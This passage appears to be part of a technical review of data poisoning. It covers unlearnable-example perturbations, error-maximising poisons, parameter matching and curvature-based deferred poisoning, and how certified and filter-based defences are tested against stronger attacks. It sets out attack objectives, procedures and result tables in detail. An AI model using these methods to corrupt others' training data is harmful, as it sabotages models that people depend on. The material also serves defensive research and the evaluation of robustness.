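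A cleaner experiment would compute the hypergradient by the same method for several attack losses. Metagradients suit this well, because the attack objective enters the calculation only through the starting vector $a_T$. An attacker could replace cross-entropy with reversed cross-entropy, the wrong-class probability or the tanh of the margin without changing the rest of the procedure. The updates use only the sign of the gradient, so a loss with larger values wouldn't get larger steps. The experiment would have to keep the network, the 1,000 images and the number of steps fixed, and should report both the cross-entropy and the error rate on test data for each run.

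If all the losses led to about the same error rate, the choice among them would matter little in that setting. If cross-entropy reached the highest loss but another objective caused more errors, cross-entropy's weaker result would be due to the objective itself. Repeating the test with a cruder hypergradient would be worthwhile, since the best loss may depend on the optimiser, as it did in Geisler and colleagues' attacks on graphs.

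None of the studies discussed here has run this experiment. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) does the reverse, keeping cross-entropy as the attacker's loss and comparing several bilevel methods, each allowed two million single-example gradients and Hessian-vector products. For each method, a random search over 200 configurations picks the one that leaves the lowest validation accuracy, so finished attacks are selected by accuracy even though each is optimised with cross-entropy. The same limit and selection rule would work for comparing losses. The KFAC study comes close, because one of its other attacks uses the alternative loss that keeps the gradients from exploding, but it doesn't report how that loss compares with cross-entropy under the same hypergradient.

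## Perturbing whole image training sets to raise or lower the loss

An attacker who can alter every training image can do great damage with very simple objectives, without the accurate hypergradient that an attacker who controls only a few per cent of the images needs to be effective. The attacker is often the owner of the images. A social media company, for example, may want its users' photos to look normal but be useless to anyone who scrapes them to train a classifier. The owner leaves the labels unchanged and changes each pixel value by at most a small amount, usually 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which most researchers consider invisible.

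The attacks in this section alter nearly all the training data, so the learner usually sees no clean images. Their accuracy figures can't be compared with those of attacks that poison only a few per cent of the data. An attack that reduces accuracy to 6% under these conditions isn't necessarily stronger than the metagradient attack, which replaced only 2.5% of the images.

### Aligning the training gradient

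Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, start from the usual bilevel problem. To avoid differentiating through the whole training run, they train one network on clean data, fix its parameters $\theta$, and look for perturbations $\Delta$ that minimise an *alignment loss*:

$$\mathcal{A}(\Delta) = 1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L'(D),\; \nabla_\theta L(D + \Delta)\Big), \qquad L' = -\sum_i \log\big(1 - p_i\big)$$

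$D$ is the clean training set, $L$ is the ordinary cross-entropy, and $p_i$ here is the probability the network gives to the correct class of image $i$. The adversarial loss $L'$ falls when the network becomes less confident in the correct labels. If the gradient of $L$ on the perturbed images points the same way as the gradient of $L'$ on the clean ones, a training step that lowers the first loss also lowers the second, so ordinary training makes the network worse.

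With two classes, $L'$ is the reversed cross-entropy derived earlier. With more classes, it uses the total probability of all the wrong classes, and this version gives no lower bound on the error.

Fowl and colleagues don't compare $L'$ with plain negated cross-entropy, so their results can't show whether reversing the loss helps. It probably does, because, as in the two-class case, $L'$ gives the most weight to confidently correct images, which cross-entropy almost ignores. The attacker also computes the target gradient on a trained network, where the cross-entropy gradients of the clean images sum to nearly zero. Negating that sum gives no reliable direction, whereas $L'$ is far from its own minimum there.

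The attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 93.2% to 36.8%, while random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.5%. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 37.6%. The CIFAR-10 result isn't very stable. Elsewhere in the same paper, the attack leaves a ResNet-18 at 45% or 47%, and at 55% when the victim uses an independent training program. The attacker aligns the gradients only at the parameters of a network already trained on clean data, which is a weakness because the victim starts from random weights and may never come near those parameters.

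The attacker can find the target direction using only part of the data set. Training the network and computing the gradient on 10% of the images worked about as well as using all of them, but with 5% the victim's accuracy rose to 75%.

### Raising the loss of a fixed network

Later in 2021, the same group found a stronger attack that is also simpler. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, again train a network on clean data and fix its parameters $\theta^*$. They then perturb each training image to raise this network's cross-entropy:

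$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(\theta^*;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i\big)$$

The norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The perturbed images are ordinary adversarial examples, which attackers normally use to fool a trained model, but here they are used as training data and keep their correct labels. In the *class-targeted* version, the attacker picks a wrong class $g(y)$ for each class $y$ and minimises the cross-entropy with respect to $g(y)$. For example, the attacker might perturb every dog image towards "cat". The table shows the accuracy of new networks trained on the perturbed images.

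| Data and victim | Pixel limit | Clean | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 4/255 | 92.2% | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 94.6% | 40.1% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 94.6% | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 66.6% | 45.1% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 36.6% | 1.5% |

The untargeted and class-targeted versions do about equally well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the class-targeted version is far stronger on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted perturbations push images from many classes towards the same few, so the perturbations predict the label poorly and the victim model doesn't learn to rely on them. The reported untargeted results also somewhat overstate that version's strength, which varies with the random starting point, because the table uses one of the better perturbed sets.

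A ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of the perturbed training images, but its accuracy on the original versions of those images was 6.2%. Random guessing gives 10%, so the classifier must have learned something misleading from the perturbed images rather than failing to learn from them.

Fowl and colleagues argue that the victim model learns real features with the wrong labels. Perturbing an image of a dog towards the class "cat" adds faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats. In the training set, these patterns appear only in images labelled "dog", so the victim learns to associate them with that label. Clean photographs of cats contain the same patterns, so the victim classifies them as dogs at test time. The victim's errors on clean images matched this explanation, class by class.

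A relabelling experiment supports the explanation. When Fowl and colleagues gave the perturbed images the labels that the fixed network assigned to them, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6% to between 76% and 79%. To check whether the labels alone carried the information, they used the same network to relabel photographs of house numbers. Training on those photographs gave only 30% accuracy, so most of the useful information was in the perturbed images.

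Replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss left ResNet-18 at 48.4% accuracy instead of 6.3%. The Carlini-Wagner loss is based on how far the highest-scoring wrong class leads the correct one, much like the margin objective that finds errors most directly at test time. In its usual form, the attacker gains nothing from increasing that lead beyond a set amount. With cross-entropy, the attacker keeps gaining by strengthening the wrong-class patterns that the victim learns from. This may explain the difference, though Fowl and colleagues don't test it. Their result does show that a loss designed to find errors on a fixed network need not produce the best training poison.

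### Lowering the loss during training

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, do the reverse. Their perturbations make the training loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i\big)$$

Both minimisations have the same objective, so the owner isn't working against the learner in the usual sense. The owner trains a network for a few steps, then adjusts each image's perturbation to lower the loss further, and repeats this until the training error is almost zero. The training phases have to be short, presumably because a network that trains for long fits the images by itself, leaving little loss for the perturbations to remove.

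Huang and colleagues created one version with a separate perturbation for each image and another with a single perturbation shared by all images in a class. All the figures below are for ResNet-18 with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Data | Clean | One perturbation per image | Clean, second set of runs | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 19.9% | 95.0% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 14.8% | 70.5% | 4.0% |
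| 100 ImageNet classes | 60.4% | 12.2% | 76.5% | 2.7% |

A network trained on images perturbed to lower the loss learns the link between the perturbations and the labels. Clean test images have no such perturbations, so what it learned is of little use on them. "Unlearnable Examples" describes the method as tricking the network into believing that there is nothing to learn. An image with almost no loss does produce almost no gradient, but the network still has to learn the link to reach that low loss.

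In the same paper, error-maximising perturbations chosen separately for each image did not stop the network from learning, which contradicts the results of Fowl and colleagues. Huang and colleagues took 20 gradient steps to find each perturbation, while Fowl and colleagues took 250. The number of steps matters, but it may not fully explain the difference, because Fowl and colleagues still reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.5% with only 50 steps.

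### How opposite objectives lead to the same result

The error-maximising attacker raises the loss of a fixed network already trained on clean images, while the error-minimising attacker lowers the loss of a network being trained alongside the perturbations. Neither attacker computes the victim's loss on clean test images, although both want it to be high. Both attacks leave the victim with a low training loss because the perturbations help it predict the labels.

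A change too small to see can still strongly indicate an image's class, because a network can add it up over the whole image. Suppose the owner adds one random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 to every image of a class in CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values. A detector multiplies each value by the sign of the pattern at that position and sums the results. The pattern contributes 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, while the original image contributes only about 14 in either direction, assuming centred pixel values with a typical spread of 0.25. The detector can identify the class without learning anything about its content.

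Huang and colleagues found that random patterns work if all images of a class share the same one. But the victim could avoid most of the harm by stopping training after about 15 epochs, before the model came to rely on the pattern. Error-minimising perturbations were effective from the start of training.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, review further evidence for this account. Yu and colleagues trained linear models to predict the labels from the perturbations alone. The models classified more than 90% of the training examples correctly for four attacks, including both error-maximising and error-minimising ones. Yu and colleagues then generated simple patterns with this property without optimising any loss, and these also ruined training. A simple link between perturbation and label is therefore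 enough to ruin training, whichever direction the attacker pushes the loss, but it isn't necessary. Autoregressive perturbations, in which a fixed rule computes each value from its neighbours, also lower accuracy, even though linear models can't separate them by class.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on images with error-minimising perturbations reached about 20% accuracy on clean test images, somewhat above chance, while one trained on images with error-maximising perturbations scored below chance. This would be expected if the first model relies on a feature that clean images lack, and the second on a feature that appears in clean images of a different class.

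### When some of the images stay clean

These attacks lose most of their effect once the victim also has clean data. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, a network trained on the whole set reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for one trained only on the clean 20%. Fowl and colleagues got a similar result with error-maximising perturbations. With 10% of the images clean, training on both clean and altered images gave 85.3% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the clean images alone.

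A data owner might accept this outcome because the altered images added almost nothing of value, but an attacker who wants the finished model to fail would not. The right baseline for such an attack is the accuracy of a network trained on the clean images alone, because withholding images also lowers accuracy.

An owner can still protect particular people or classes by altering all of their images. Huang and colleagues did this for 50 people in a face data set with more than 10,000 others. The trained network recognised 16% of clean photographs of the 50, compared with 86% for everyone else. Class-targeted perturbations lowered the recognition rate to 8% in the experiment by Fowl and colleagues.

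Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, want to lower overall accuracy even when clean data are present. They argue that the usual bilevel objective conflicts with itself in this case, because the learner minimises the loss on clean images while the attacker maximises it on images from the same distribution. Their *parameter matching attack* instead aims at a chosen model. The attacker trains a "destination" network on clean images mixed with wrongly labelled ones, and then perturbs the images, with their correct labels, to minimise

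$$d = \frac{\lVert \theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1} - \theta^{\text{des}}_{t} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\theta_{t+1}$ are the parameters after one more training step on the mixture of clean and perturbed images, and $\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}$ are those of the destination network after the same step. The denominator keeps the objective from shrinking as training slows down. The attacker trains both networks side by side and updates the perturbations after every step, which avoids a full training run for each update. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's clean images can use other images from the same source.

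The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of 25/255. The clean model reaches 94.1%.

| Attack | 40% altered | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 19.2% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 91.9% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| Parameter matching | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 19.4% |

Parameter matching can greatly reduce accuracy even when some training images are left clean. When it altered 80% of the images with a limit of 25/255, the victim's accuracy was far below the 84.3% that Huang and colleagues got by training on the clean 20% alone, although the training procedures differ. But that limit allows changes of almost a tenth of the full brightness range, which are hard to call imperceptible. At the usual limit of 8/255, altering 80% of the images left accuracy at 90.9%. Altering 20% had little effect even at 25/255.

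The attack's name also describes it only loosely. Yu and Sakuma computed the perturbations with a small convolutional network and trained a ResNet-18 on the perturbed images. The two networks have different numbers of parameters, so the ResNet-18's parameters can't have moved close to the destination parameters. The perturbed images must have some more general effect that transfers between networks, and the distance between parameters is only a proxy for that effect.

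A victim who collects images from several sources can also train a separate network on each one. The network trained on the poisoned source performs very badly, and in Yu and Sakuma's test this identified the source every time. If the victim then discards that source, the attack on the finished model fails, although the owner of the images has still kept them out of use.

### Leaving accuracy alone and sharpening the loss

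A sudden drop in accuracy tells the victim that something is wrong. In 2026, He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning*, proposed an attack meant to leave accuracy on clean images unchanged while making the model fail when inputs change slightly. Their objective concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the image instead of the parameters. For a small change $h$ to an image $x$,

$$\ell(x+h) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla\ell(x)^\top h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, h^\top H h$$

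where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. The loss at $x$ can be low while large entries in $H$ make it rise steeply nearby. The attacker alternates between training a network on both clean and perturbed images and updating the perturbations with the network fixed:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell(x+\delta) - \operatorname{tr}\big(H^\top H\big)$$

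The second term is the sum of the squared entries of $H$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has over nine million entries and took about 8 seconds to compute. The attacker therefore replaces this sum with $\lVert Hv\rVert^2$ for a single unit vector $v$, which can't exceed the full sum and takes about 0.008 seconds to compute.

The last two columns below give the smallest change that made the model fail under DeepFool, a test-time attack that searches for such changes. The figures are percentages of the image's own size.

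| Data and victim | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Smallest change, clean | Smallest change, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% | 72% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 1.19 | 0.32 |
| SVHN house numbers, VGG16 | 95% | 88% | 5.39 | 1.10 |

The poisoned models were much easier to fool in every case, and ordinary noise also affected them more. With Gaussian noise, the clean VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% to 80%, and the poisoned one's fell from 75% to 45%.

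The claim that accuracy stays normal holds only on TinyImageNet. A 14-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be obvious to anyone who knew what accuracy to expect, and raising the pixel limit from 3/255 to 8/255 lowered the poisoned VGG16's accuracy further, to 67%. One possible reason is that the attacker's own network trains on both clean and perturbed images, whereas the victim trains only on perturbed ones. The objective also places images where the attacker's current network has high curvature, which does not directly require a newly trained network to have a sharp loss. Only the experiments show that the effect carries over to the victim.

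### Where the methods stood in 2026

Hapuarachchi and Xiong's review centres on the *neural tangent generalisation attack* (NTGA), which Yuan and Wu introduced in 2021. This attack keeps the original goal of maximising held-out loss after training but replaces the network with a mathematical approximation. For an infinitely wide network trained with squared error, the average prediction on validation images after training time $t$ has a closed form:

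$$\bar f_t = K_{VD}\, K_{DD}^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta K_{DD}\, t}\big)\, Y_D$$

$K_{DD}$ contains the similarities between pairs of training images, and $K_{VD}$ those between validation and training images, both measured by the gradients of the network's output. $Y_D$ contains the training labels, and $\eta$ is the step size. The attacker can differentiate this formula with respect to the training images without training a network. The formula also doesn't depend on one particular set of trained weights, which may help the attack transfer to unknown networks.

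NTGA isn't the strongest method in practice, even though it optimises the right quantity for an idealised network. Hapuarachchi and Xiong compared it on CIFAR-10 with seven other methods, six of which appear below. The first two columns give test accuracy, so lower figures mean a more effective attack. The last column gives the share of perturbed training images that a logistic regression can fit, which is 48% for clean images.

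| Method | ResNet-50, ordinary training | VGG19, adversarial training | Fit of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 55.3% | 83.4% | 99.8% |
| Error-maximising | 76.6% | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Error-minimising | 30.8% | 72.4% | 100.0% |
| Robust error-minimising | 52.9% | 51.1% | 77.8% |
| Artificial linear patterns | 47.3% | 85.8% | 100.0% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.2% | 12.2% | 100.0% |
| Autoregressive | 58.0% | 79.9% | 48.8% |

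The 76.6% for error-maximising perturbations is far higher than the 6.3% that Fowl and colleagues reported for ResNet-18. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe their ResNet-50 as pretrained, and a network that already has useful features can rely less on the perturbations. One earlier study ranks the error-maximising attack above NTGA, and another ranks it below. The order in the first column may therefore not hold for another network or training procedure.

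Adversarial training, the countermeasure in the second column, alters each training image to make the current network fail on it, then trains on the altered version. The network can't rely on a faint pattern that these changes can erase, so it has to use stronger features. A VGG19 trained this way on clean data reaches about 85% accuracy, and most of the attacks barely lower it. But the method reduces accuracy on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean ImageNet drops from 76% to 48% with adversarial training.

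*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adapts the error-minimising objective to this defence. Adversarial changes can still raise the loss on ordinary error-minimising images considerably, so an adversarially trained network continues to learn from them. The robust version minimises the loss that remains after the worst such change $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \min_{\delta_i}\; \max_{\rho_i}\; \ell\big(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i + \rho_i,\, y_i\big)$$

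In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's test, this left the VGG19 at 51% accuracy. The one-pixel shortcut, which marks each class by changing a single pixel, did far more damage. Their adversarial training allowed changes of at most 4/255 per value, too small to hide a large change to one pixel.

The victim also has defences that take less computation. Converting images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEG files removes much of the effect of many of these attacks. In one study that Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite, learning the linear patterns and then removing them from the data raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on NTGA images from 41% to 82%. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise different versions of the same image without using labels, also withstood error-maximising and error-minimising perturbations. This fits the explanation above, because a network trained without labels cannot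 learn a link between perturbations and labels.

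## What the choice of attack objective means for testing defences

Researchers usually test a defence by running known attacks against it. If the strongest of these raises the defended classifier's error to 10%, an attacker with the same budget can cause at least that much error, and a better attack may cause more. The test therefore gives a lower limit on the worst-case error, while a certificate gives an upper limit. If the tester's attack optimises the wrong quantity, the lower limit is too low and the defence looks better than it is.

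### From worst-case test loss to a computable bound

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, computed both limits for sanitisation defences, which remove suspicious examples before training. The defender discards every example outside a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ and trains an SVM on the rest. The goal is to limit the highest test loss that any attacker could cause. This takes four steps:

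1. Replace the test loss with the loss on the clean training data. The two are close if the data set is large and the learner penalises large weights.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned examples that pass the filter. Loss is never negative, so the total can only go up.
3. Assume that the filter removes no clean examples that matter, so the defender trains on all the clean data and the surviving poison. The attacker now maximises exactly what the defender minimises, and the worst case is
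$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}}\; \min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(\theta;x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \ell(\theta;x,y)\Big]$$
4. Swap the maximum and the minimum, which can only raise the value:
$$M \le \min_\theta U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta;x,y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta;x,y)$$

With $\theta$ fixed, the attacker can do no better than repeat the single worst acceptable example, so the last term is simple. Every $\theta$ gives a valid limit, and the tester looks for the lowest. The algorithm repeatedly finds the worst acceptable example for the current model and takes a gradient step that includes it. These examples also form an attack. For a convex loss, the gap between the limit and the combined loss this attack achieves shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned examples grows.

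The first and third steps are approximations, so the certificate is approximate. It also bounds the hinge loss, not the number of errors. The spam filter with emails at $x = 2, 1, -1$ and $-2$ shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose the penalty on large weights is very weak and the attacker may add emails with scores between −2 and 2.

| Poisoned emails | Certified limit on the combined loss | Clean hinge loss after the attack | Clean emails misclassified |
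|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

The limits in the second column are exact, because the attacker can reach each of them with emails at −2 labelled "spam". But with one poisoned email, 0.5 of the 0.75 is the loss on that email, and the other 0.25 comes from correct predictions with small margins. A hinge loss of 0.75 is compatible with up to three mistakes, although the attacker can't cause any. With two poisoned emails, the limit exceeds 1, so it doesn't restrict the number of mistakes.

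When the certified loss is small, the bound is much more useful. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a defence that is given the true centre of each class and removes examples too far from it, either in straight-line distance or along the line between the two centres. With 30% poison, they certified an error rate of at most 7% for the digits 1 and 7 and at most 10% for the photographs of dogs and fish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. The same defence failed on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The gap between the certificate and the best attack was also wide on text, partly because the certificate allows fractional word counts, which no real document has.

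A real defender doesn't know the true centres and has to estimate them from data that include the poison. The attacker can then shift the estimated centres, which rotates the line between them and lets more extreme examples through. The next table shows the effect with 30% poison.

| Data | Hinge loss, clean | Hinge loss, poisoned | Error, clean | Error, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1% | 40% |
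| Dogs and fish | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1% | 22% |

The error on the digits is far above the 7% certified for the defence that knows the true centres, so the certificate gives no assurance about the version a defender could use. However, the digits remained safe with up to 5% poison. The table also shows a mismatch between loss and errors, since the poisoned losses differ by only about a sixth but one error rate is almost twice the other.

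### Five filters and a misleading result

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) attacked a wider range of filters with at most 3% poisoned data. Each filter removes the 5% of examples in each class that look most suspicious. Two use distances from the class centres, as above. A third removes examples that have a high loss under a model trained on all the data, a fourth removes those that lie outside the main directions of variation in the data, and a fifth removes those that are far from their nearest neighbours.

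These filters detect examples that are unusual on their own. An attacker can coordinate the poison so that the examples look normal next to one another, and can search only among examples that the distance filters accept. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged an attack by its result against the most effective filter. The table gives those results for linear SVMs with 3% poison.

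| Attack | Error on Enron emails | Error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Gradient ascent on the test loss | 18.3% | not run, too slow | 286 minutes |
| KKT attack | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max attack with decoy parameters | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The attacker has a large advantage in these tests because it knows the test set and uses it to choose among candidate attacks. Koh and colleagues defend this setup as a worst case that a secure system should withstand.

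The original min-max attack maximises the combined loss $M$, the quantity in the 2017 certificate. Against the filter that removes high-loss examples, it raised the error on Enron only to 10.0%. When the attacker's budget is small, the learner can fit the clean data without fitting the poison. The combined loss is then high because the poisoned examples have high loss, and the filter removes such examples. Koh and colleagues kept the search but required every poisoned example to have a low loss under decoy parameters, the parameters of a bad model chosen in advance, and the error rose to about 24%. A defender who had tested the filter only with the original attack would have underestimated the possible damage by more than half, even though that attack comes close to the maximum of its own objective.

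Technical weaknesses in an attack can mislead a tester as much as the choice of objective can. A basic gradient attack that lacked the smoothed hinge, the coordinated placement and the better handling of whole-number features never raised the error on Enron above 10%.

### A hinge attack on a logistic learner

The attacks above assume that the attacker knows which loss the learner minimises. To find out how much this matters, Koh and colleagues tested attacks computed for an SVM on Enron against two other learners. One minimised the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The other kept the hinge loss but made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, so it only came close to the minimum.

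All three attacks remained effective in both tests against every filter except the one based on loss, which greatly reduced the damage. The other filters use only an email's features, so the learner doesn't affect which poison they remove. The loss filter depends on the trained model, so an attacker can get poison past it by giving that poison a low loss under the expected model, but under a different model some of it may have a high loss and be removed.

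In the spam filter with one poisoned email at −8, the poisoned email has the lowest loss whether the filter is trained with the hinge loss or the logistic loss. Training with the hinge loss gives a weight of $-0.125$, where the poisoned email has zero loss and the clean ones have losses of 1.13 or 1.25. Training with the logistic loss gives a weight of about −0.055, and the gap is much smaller: the poisoned email has a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.72 or 0.75 for the clean ones. The filter misclassifies all four clean emails in both cases.

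Koh and colleagues conclude that attackers should leave a safety margin by choosing poison with an even lower expected loss. Testers should be cautious about the loss filter's success here, because it may only mean that the attacker assumed the wrong model. An attack computed for the logistic learner could do more damage.

The experiment changes the learner's loss, while the attacker continues to maximise the hinge loss on the test data. It shows that an attacker can be wrong about the inner problem and still succeed, but it does not test whether a different outer objective would cause more errors. The mismatch is also mild, because the hinge and logistic losses give similar weight to badly misclassified examples.

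Koh and colleagues computed every attack for one strength of the penalty on large weights, then trained the learner with penalties up to ten times weaker or stronger. This mismatch affected the attacks differently. With the weakest penalty and the filter based on distance from the class centre, error was below 10% under the gradient attack but still reached 22% under the min-max attack. A tester who used only the gradient attack could have credited the weak penalty with most of the protection.

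### When a stand-in gives a stronger attack

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied attackers who compute the poison on a stand-in model. Let $\hat\delta$ be the change to a poisoned example that the attacker computed on the stand-in, and let $\nabla A$ be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to that example. For small changes, the victim's loss rises by about $\hat\delta^\top \nabla A$. If the attacker limits the length of the change, the rise relative to an attack computed on the victim itself is

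$$R = \frac{\nabla \hat A^{\top}\, \nabla A}{\lVert\nabla \hat A\rVert\,\lVert\nabla A\rVert}$$

where $\nabla\hat A$ is the gradient for the stand-in. This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it can't exceed 1. According to this approximation, a stand-in is never better than the real victim.

Experiments by Demontis and colleagues contradict this. They trained classifiers on 500 images of the digits 8 and 9 and raised the share of poison in the training set to 20%. Each attack maximised the validation loss of the model the attacker used to compute it. The table gives the victim's error rate, averaged over ten random splits of the data. "Weak" and "strong" describe the penalty on large weights.

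| Model used to compute the attack | Victim: SVM, weak | SVM, strong | Logistic, weak | Logistic, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| The victim itself | 34% | 9% | 31% | 28% |
| Stand-in: SVM, weak | 29% | 6% | 19% | 6% |
| Stand-in: SVM, strong | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| Stand-in: logistic, weak | 33% | 7% | 32% | 8% |
| Stand-in: logistic, strong | 40% | 26% | 37% | 26% |

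An attacker with full knowledge of the strongly penalised SVM raised its error only to 9%, but using a strongly penalised logistic stand-in raised it to 26%. Anyone who tested this SVM by maximising its own hinge loss would have called it robust. On photographs of faces, the corresponding attacks raised the error from a clean 17% to 30% and 41% respectively.

Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother stand-in can lead the search to a better local maximum. That is plausible, but switching to the logistic stand-in changes both the attacker's loss and the model, so either could be responsible. They recommend stand-ins with about the same penalty strength as the victim, but note that the strongly penalised logistic and ridge models are exceptions that transfer better to linear victims. Gradient alignment was only a rough guide to the relative damage from poisoning, with a correlation of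 0.31, compared with 0.91 for attacks on test inputs in the same digit task.

Poisoning barely affected random forests in these tests, and the neural networks' error on the digits never exceeded 12%. But no attacker computed poison for either type of model, so these results are weak evidence of robustness.

The two studies also appear to disagree about penalties. Demontis and colleagues generally found strongly penalised models harder to poison, while Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty usually increased the damage on Enron when only the centre-distance filter was in place. The attacker recomputed the poison for each victim in the first study but kept it the same in the second, and the studies used different data. The SVM that looked very resistant in the first study was also much less resistant once the attacker used a better stand-in, so the general advice to use strong penalties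 is weakly supported.

### Data sets that resist known attacks

Attacks sometimes fail even when the learner has no defence. In their 2023 study of linear classifiers, Suya and colleagues asked why, and solved a simple case exactly. In this case, each class follows a normal distribution over a single feature, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two means are a distance $d$ apart. The learner uses the hinge loss to choose a threshold and assign a class to each side. The attacker may add examples with values between $-u$ and $u$.

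In this case the best attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If the budget and $u$ are large enough, the learner swaps the sides and gets most examples wrong. Otherwise, the attacker can only move the threshold by some distance $s$, which gives an error rate of

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{2s-d}{2\sigma}\right) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2s-d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

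where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the centres are four standard deviations apart, moving the threshold by one standard deviation raises the error from 2.3% to 8.0%. If they are six apart, the same move raises it only from 0.1% to 1.1%, because few examples lie near the threshold. Wide separation also makes swapping the sides harder, since the swapped classifier would have a very high loss on the clean data. A wide permitted range makes it easier, because each poisoned example can then have a higher loss under the honest classifier.

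For linear classifiers with many features, Suya and colleagues prove a limit that uses the same ingredients. With the hinge loss it reads

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,(1 + S)$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean model's average loss on clean data, and $S$ is the width of the permitted region, measured along the clean model's weights. This is essentially $U(\theta)$ from the 2017 certificate, evaluated at the clean model. Suppose the clean loss is 0.02 and the budget is 3%. If $S$ is 2, no attack can cause an error above 11%. If $S$ is 50, the formula gives 155%, which is no limit at all.

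They then checked whether the same factors explain why the four leading attacks, with 3% poison, damage undefended linear SVMs much more on some data sets than on others. The second-to-last column gives the distance between the classes divided by their spread, and the last column gives that distance divided by the width of the permitted region. All three quantities are measured along the clean model's weight vector.

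| Data set | Clean error | Highest increase, in points | Separation / spread | Separation / region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult census data | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
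| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios are high for the data sets that resist poisoning and very low for the Enron emails. Clean error is a poor predictor of how easily a data set can be poisoned. Suya and colleagues filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the clean model's boundary, which almost eliminated the clean errors but didn't make the data harder to poison.

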